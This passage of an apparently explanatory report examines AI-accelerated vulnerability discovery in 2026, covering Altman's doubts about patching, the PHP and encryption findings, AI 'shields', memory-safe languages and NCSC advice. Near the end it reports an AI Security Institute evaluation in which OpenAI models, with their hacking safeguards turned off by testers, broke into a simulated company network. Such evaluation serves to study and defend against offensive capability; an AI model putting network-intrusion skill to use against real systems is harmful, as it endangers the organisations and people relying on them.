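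The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum encryption standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. This suggests they take the findings seriously, since changing encryption throughout a large company is a lot of work.

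Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, supported the companies' account. It confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the post-quantum standards.

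The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). Bitcoin's price nevertheless fell sharply.

Of these findings, this one best fits Altman's phrase about the "normal threat model", because designers of secure systems generally have to assume that the mathematics is sound. But it is not a hardware flaw, and the announcement doesn't confirm his claim about hardware.

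However, it could become a hardware problem for some devices. If a phone's boot ROM uses one of the weakened algorithms to check software, an update may not be able to replace the algorithm. The companies have not named the algorithms, so nobody outside the small group that knows the details can tell which devices would be affected.

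## Whether patching can keep up

At Stanford, Altman said he no longer expected people to be able to "just patch all the bugs". He was talking about computer security in general, so his doubt covers software that its makers can fix as well as chips that they can't. That is a bigger claim than the one about hardware, because most security work assumes that makers will issue patches and owners will install them.

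### Altman's argument

Altman didn't set out his reasons in order. Some come from the Stanford talk, and others from his conversation with John Collison of Stripe, which Collison's podcast published on 29 October. Together they make an argument in four steps:

1. Models keep getting better at finding flaws, so this year's search misses some that next year's model will find.
2. People have used the models on only part of the world's code.
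3. Organisations fix what a model has found and then stop looking.
4. New flaws will therefore keep turning up in systems whose owners think they have dealt with the problem, and patching alone won't make those systems safe.

The first step has good support, most clearly from Anthropic's Firefox experiment, in which one model produced two working exploits and its successor produced 181. The third step is mostly Altman's impression of other leaders, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because if models improve fast enough, even an organisation that never stops looking for flaws will always have some it hasn't found.

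The argument is weaker about repair, because the same models also help people write patches. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. A program that nobody changed would have a limited number of flaws, and each good repair would leave fewer, but developers keep adding code, so new flaws keep appearing.

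Whether patching keeps up depends on how fast people can find flaws, write fixes and install them. AI models have sped up finding flaws and writing fixes, but they have done much less to speed up installation. In the PHP case, many owners were still running versions that PHP's developers had stopped updating.

### Why the PHP flaws took so long to find

Collison asked Altman why it had taken a year to find the PHP bugs when models were already known to be good at this work. According to Cheeky Pint's published transcript, Altman said that the models were still improving quickly and that people "just hadn't really used them to go look at everything out there". He expected the world to have many more serious vulnerabilities than people think, including people who follow the subject and already expect a lot.

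The second reason doesn't fit PHP very well. Others had run AI-assisted audits of PHP before Calif started, and PHP's developers had known about one of the weaknesses since 2024. Better models, or better questions from Calif, explain the timing more convincingly than a lack of attention. Altman's point probably applies better to the huge amount of less famous code that nobody has paid anyone to examine.

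Collison also asked whether "the cyber RL" had been a mistake. RL, or reinforcement learning, trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds. Collison's point was that the models had become good at hacking partly because developers had trained them for it, not just because they had become more capable in general. Altman accepted that people might reasonably ask who had wanted this. He said his field had not done a great job of explaining why the technology's benefits were worth its possible harms.

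This is relevant to the first step of Altman's argument. At Stanford, he said other leaders had failed to foresee the models' improvement. But part of that improvement, at least in hacking, results from choices that OpenAI and its competitors make.

### The "defense shield"

At Stanford, Altman proposed to "completely switch the defense model" and use the same AI technology to build "a new kind of defense shield". Dellinger doesn't quote him on what the shield would do, and EconoTimes says only that defenders may need AI to develop a different form of protection. Altman could have meant a program that blocks attacks as they happen, a system that repairs software by itself, or something that doesn't exist yet.

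A month later, on 23 November, OpenAI and the network equipment maker Cisco introduced Shirudo, open-source software that helps operators protect running Linux systems while they roll out patches. The tool matches Altman's phrase, although OpenAI did not present it as the shield he had described. In a controlled test, OpenAI's coding agent Codex generated a "shield" that blocked an attempted exploit, called Java4Shell, against a running copy of the search program Elasticsearch without requiring a restart.

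Shirudo's shields are mitigations, in the terms used for chip flaws. They could be valuable in a case like PHP, where owners needed protection for the hours or days before they could update. But one successful test against one exploit is little evidence of how often a shield would fail or block something a business needs.

In September, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained why defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers do (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). His reasoning was that an attacker's program gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or it doesn't, and automated tools do well with signals like that. Defenders often have no such signal. If nothing bad happens after they make a change, the change may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack.

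Defenders can also do more harm by making a mistake. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a defender works on the live systems that an organisation needs, and a bad firewall rule can cut off customers just as an intruder might. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that does the same damage. He concluded that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

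Chismon did not reject the idea. The NCSC is building its own system, Cyber Shield, in which AI agents are meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. He suggested that organisations start by giving AI low-risk jobs, such as summarising reports of new threats, and judge anything more ambitious by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. But he thought that how to let AI defend systems independently and safely was still an unsolved problem, and that nobody should wait for a solution.

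His objection is strongest against an AI defense that acts without human review. It is weaker against a model that drafts a fix for an engineer to check, which is how engineers already did much of the repair work in 2026. But checking takes time, and attackers who use AI don't have to wait for approval.

### Redesigning systems

Altman went beyond the idea of a shield when he spoke with Collison. Collison suggested that fixing software was only part of the answer and that people might need to change the architecture, meaning how the parts of a system fit together. He said this would be harder but "a much more durable fix", and Altman agreed that it needed to happen.

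Altman said people were increasingly talking about rethinking what it means to be "a router, or an operating system, or an application", and that some new startups planned to replace all the layers. Two years earlier, he said, that would have seemed insane because there was too much code to write, but with AI "maybe soon you can". He said he would bet on "a completely new sort of model" for making systems and networks.

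Altman named no startup and gave no date. He also didn't address Collison's more practical question of whether to rewrite a PHP codebase in the programming language Rust or upgrade PHP.

In the Israeli report of 28 October, הטוני quotes Altman as saying that the only way through is to find and fix all these problems, which seems to suggest the opposite.

The positions are compatible if they concern different periods. Nobody can replace the world's routers and operating systems in a year, so owners have to keep repairing the ones they have while somebody builds better ones. OpenAI has acted as though both positions are true. It spent the autumn patching PHP and the Linux kernel, then released Shirudo for the time before a patch is in place.

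But Altman didn't put the steps in that order in any of the published remarks, and "the only way" is hard to reconcile with a complete switch to something else. The Hebrew may be firmer than his original words.

### What memory-safe languages can remove

Rust, the language Collison mentioned, is an example of how a redesign can remove a whole class of flaws. A lot of older software, including PHP, is written in C, where the programmer decides when the program sets aside memory and when it releases it. A mistake can leave the program using memory it has already released, or writing past the end of the space it set aside. An attacker who can influence what ends up in that memory can sometimes take over the program. The October PHP flaws were of this general kind.

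Patching fixes these mistakes one at a time, after somebody has found them, while a memory-safe language prevents most of them from the start. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a finished program, tracks which part of the program is responsible for each piece of memory and won't build a program that could use memory after releasing it. Other checks happen while the program runs, so an attempt to read past the end of a list stops the program instead of revealing whatever is stored there. Java and Go get a similar result by releasing memory automatically once the program can no longer reach it.

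Rust, however, lets programmers turn off some of its checks in marked sections, which they often need to do when they work close to the hardware. No language stops a programmer from writing a login page that lets in the wrong person.

PHP also shows that flaws in the layer below a safe language can expose programs written in it. People who write websites in PHP don't manage memory by hand, so their own code is largely free of memory errors, but attackers could still exploit their sites through such errors in the C code underneath. Rewriting one website in Rust would remove only that site's dependence on the C code, while rewriting PHP itself would protect every site that installed the new version, apart from any add-ons still in C.

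Installation would still be a problem, because an owner who hasn't applied a free patch in years is unlikely to install a complete replacement. A rewrite also introduces new mistakes and may lose small corrections that developers made to the old program over decades.

The software developer Breck-McKye (2026) gives another reason for caution in *Software is breaking down at a systemic level*. After a two-day Microsoft outage in November, he argued that the way people build software is failing, and that AI is both a cause and a symptom. He quoted a former Microsoft engineer who said the company's cloud service relied on layers of quick fixes and manual repairs. The outage probably began with a network configuration failure, which a memory-safe language would not have prevented.

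Breck-McKye, who uses AI heavily in his own work, calls it both "tremendously powerful" and "corrosive if used unwisely". If he is right, Altman's plan to have AI write a new set of systems could recreate the same problem faster. The new code might have fewer memory mistakes but still be so large that nobody understands how it behaves when something goes wrong.

### Why redesign helps less with chips

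A memory-safe language restricts what a program can tell the processor to do, but it can't ensure that the processor does it properly. Spectre made correctly written programs leak their own data, and this includes programs written in Rust. Rowhammer can change data in a row of memory that the program never touched, and the compiler can't predict this. A memory-safe language also can't fix the weaknesses in encryption announced in December, because even a bug-free program would still be running a weak algorithm.

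Firmware is different because it is still code. The checkm8 flaw came from using memory after it had been released, a mistake that Rust's compiler is meant to catch. Writing the boot ROM in a memory-safe language might have avoided it, but Apple would have had to do that before making the chips.

Redesign in Collison's broader sense can help a little more. A cloud company could stop putting different customers' programs on the same processor, so that a flaw like Zenbleed couldn't expose one customer's data to another. But it would need more machines, and sharing machines is a large part of what makes cloud computing cheap. Altman's examples were routers, operating systems and applications, but not processors, where by his own account models might find something wild.

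### Complacency and old software

Others put more of the blame for the same events on neglect. In *Human complacency creates the AI age's biggest problems*, an opinion piece for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) pointed out that the PHP bugs were more than a decade old and that the language itself is 30 years old. On this view, the AI models revealed a problem that people had left alone for years.

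This partly agrees with Altman, who also complained that leaders weren't paying attention. But if neglect is the main cause, organisations can do a great deal with methods they already have, without waiting for a new kind of defence.

"Complacency" is a little unfair to PHP's developers, who had noticed the weakness but got stuck choosing a fix. It better describes the companies that had relied on PHP for years without paying for its upkeep. In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* similarly blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to longstanding weaknesses.

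Michael Daniel, president of the Cyber Threat Alliance and a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, attributed the neglect to incentives. He said in an AFP interview (New Vision, *'Tech debt coming due'*, 2026) that organisations keep software as long as possible because the risk of old software never appears as a cost in their accounts. The risk becomes visible only when something like the PHP emergency happens. Incentives explain the neglect better than laziness does, which suggests that telling leaders to take security seriously won't change much while the incentives stay the same.

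### Patching faster

Daniel agreed with Altman that a chaotic period was beginning, with "a flood of vulnerabilities, a flood of patches", but he advised patching more quickly. Small organisations without their own security staff should arrange to accept their suppliers' updates as fast as they can.

Large companies have usually tested each patch at length to avoid breaking anything. They had time to do this because a public demonstration of an attack used to take a month or two to appear, and criminals' ready-made tools took another month or two to include it. Daniel said these delays had shrunk to hours or days.

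Daniel described the new choice as a trade-off between a 1% risk that a patch breaks something and an attack that could cost $50 million. Suppose a breakage would cost $1 million, a figure he did not give. Installing the patch at once then has an expected cost of $10,000. Waiting is worse if the delay adds more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of the $50 million attack. A delay could easily add that much risk for a serious flaw in a system on the internet, but it probably wouldn't for a machine in a locked room with no network connection.

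The tradeoff between patching quickly and waiting changes when a patch that breaks a system could hurt people, as in a hospital, or when the patch itself is dangerous. Microsoft's hurried updates after Meltdown opened a new security hole in two versions of Windows. Patching faster means accepting that some updates will introduce new flaws.

Daniel also said that attackers have historically exploited only 5% or 6% of vulnerabilities and that he saw no sign of the share rising, which makes Altman's statement less alarming. If that share holds, defenders only have to patch the bugs that attackers will use, before they use them.

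But nobody knows in advance which ones those are, and if the percentage holds steady, their number will grow with the total. The rate may also be low partly because exploits took more work before AI. Daniel himself said that much of what AI tools report is either not real or in software that nobody can reach from the internet, so defenders need better ways to sort the reports.

His long-term view was more hopeful than Altman's. Within two or three years, he expected developers to use AI to check software before releasing it, so that new products would start with fewer flaws. He cited Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, who compared the clearing out of old software to a forest fire. AI checks would also work for chips at the design stage, but many old chips would stay in use for years.

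### What good practice stops

The NCSC had been telling organisations to get ready since well before the PHP emergency. Its *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* warned of a wave of patches that would address decades of technical debt, meaning work that people had put off.

On 24 November the NCSC reported that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, largely through agent programs originally built to test defences. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. But an AI agent might find in minutes a forgotten key that would once have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks were noisy and so easy to detect, though later tools might be quieter. Good security practice could prevent nearly everything the agency had seen.

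Three weeks earlier, officials had said they had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered vulnerabilities. Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses rather than the newly found ones. In that case, the immediate problem was the one Albergotti and Daniel described.

The NCSC's description of past attacks is good evidence about the autumn of 2026, and a reason to keep installing updates despite Altman's remark. It doesn't refute him, because he was talking about future attacks.

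A test published a week later gives a better idea of what might be coming. The AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with many of the recommended defences and no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports how three OpenAI models performed with the safeguards that normally limit hacking turned off.

| Model | Result | Median cost of a successful attack |
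|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol helped Calif find and exploit the PHP weakness. OpenAI released all three models between July and November, so the result went from complete failure to complete success within a few months. This strongly supports Altman's first step. It also makes the NCSC's November finding less reassuring, because this network had many of the protections the agency recommends.

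Real networks would be harder in some ways. Zero Energy had no security team watching for intruders, no cloud systems and no real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The NCSC said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, and it expected openly available models to reach a similar level during 2027.

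The NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, said that the models' progress changed the risk calculation for every organisation. It asked them to take whatever they could off the internet and to patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)". It also asked them to replace or remove any internet-facing system they couldn't scan, patch or monitor, and to assume in the meantime that somebody might already have broken into it.

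That advice is hard but possible to follow for a website. It is much harder to follow for a processor flaw, because owners can't install a fix the maker hasn't produced, and a company with thousands of servers can't replace them in hours.
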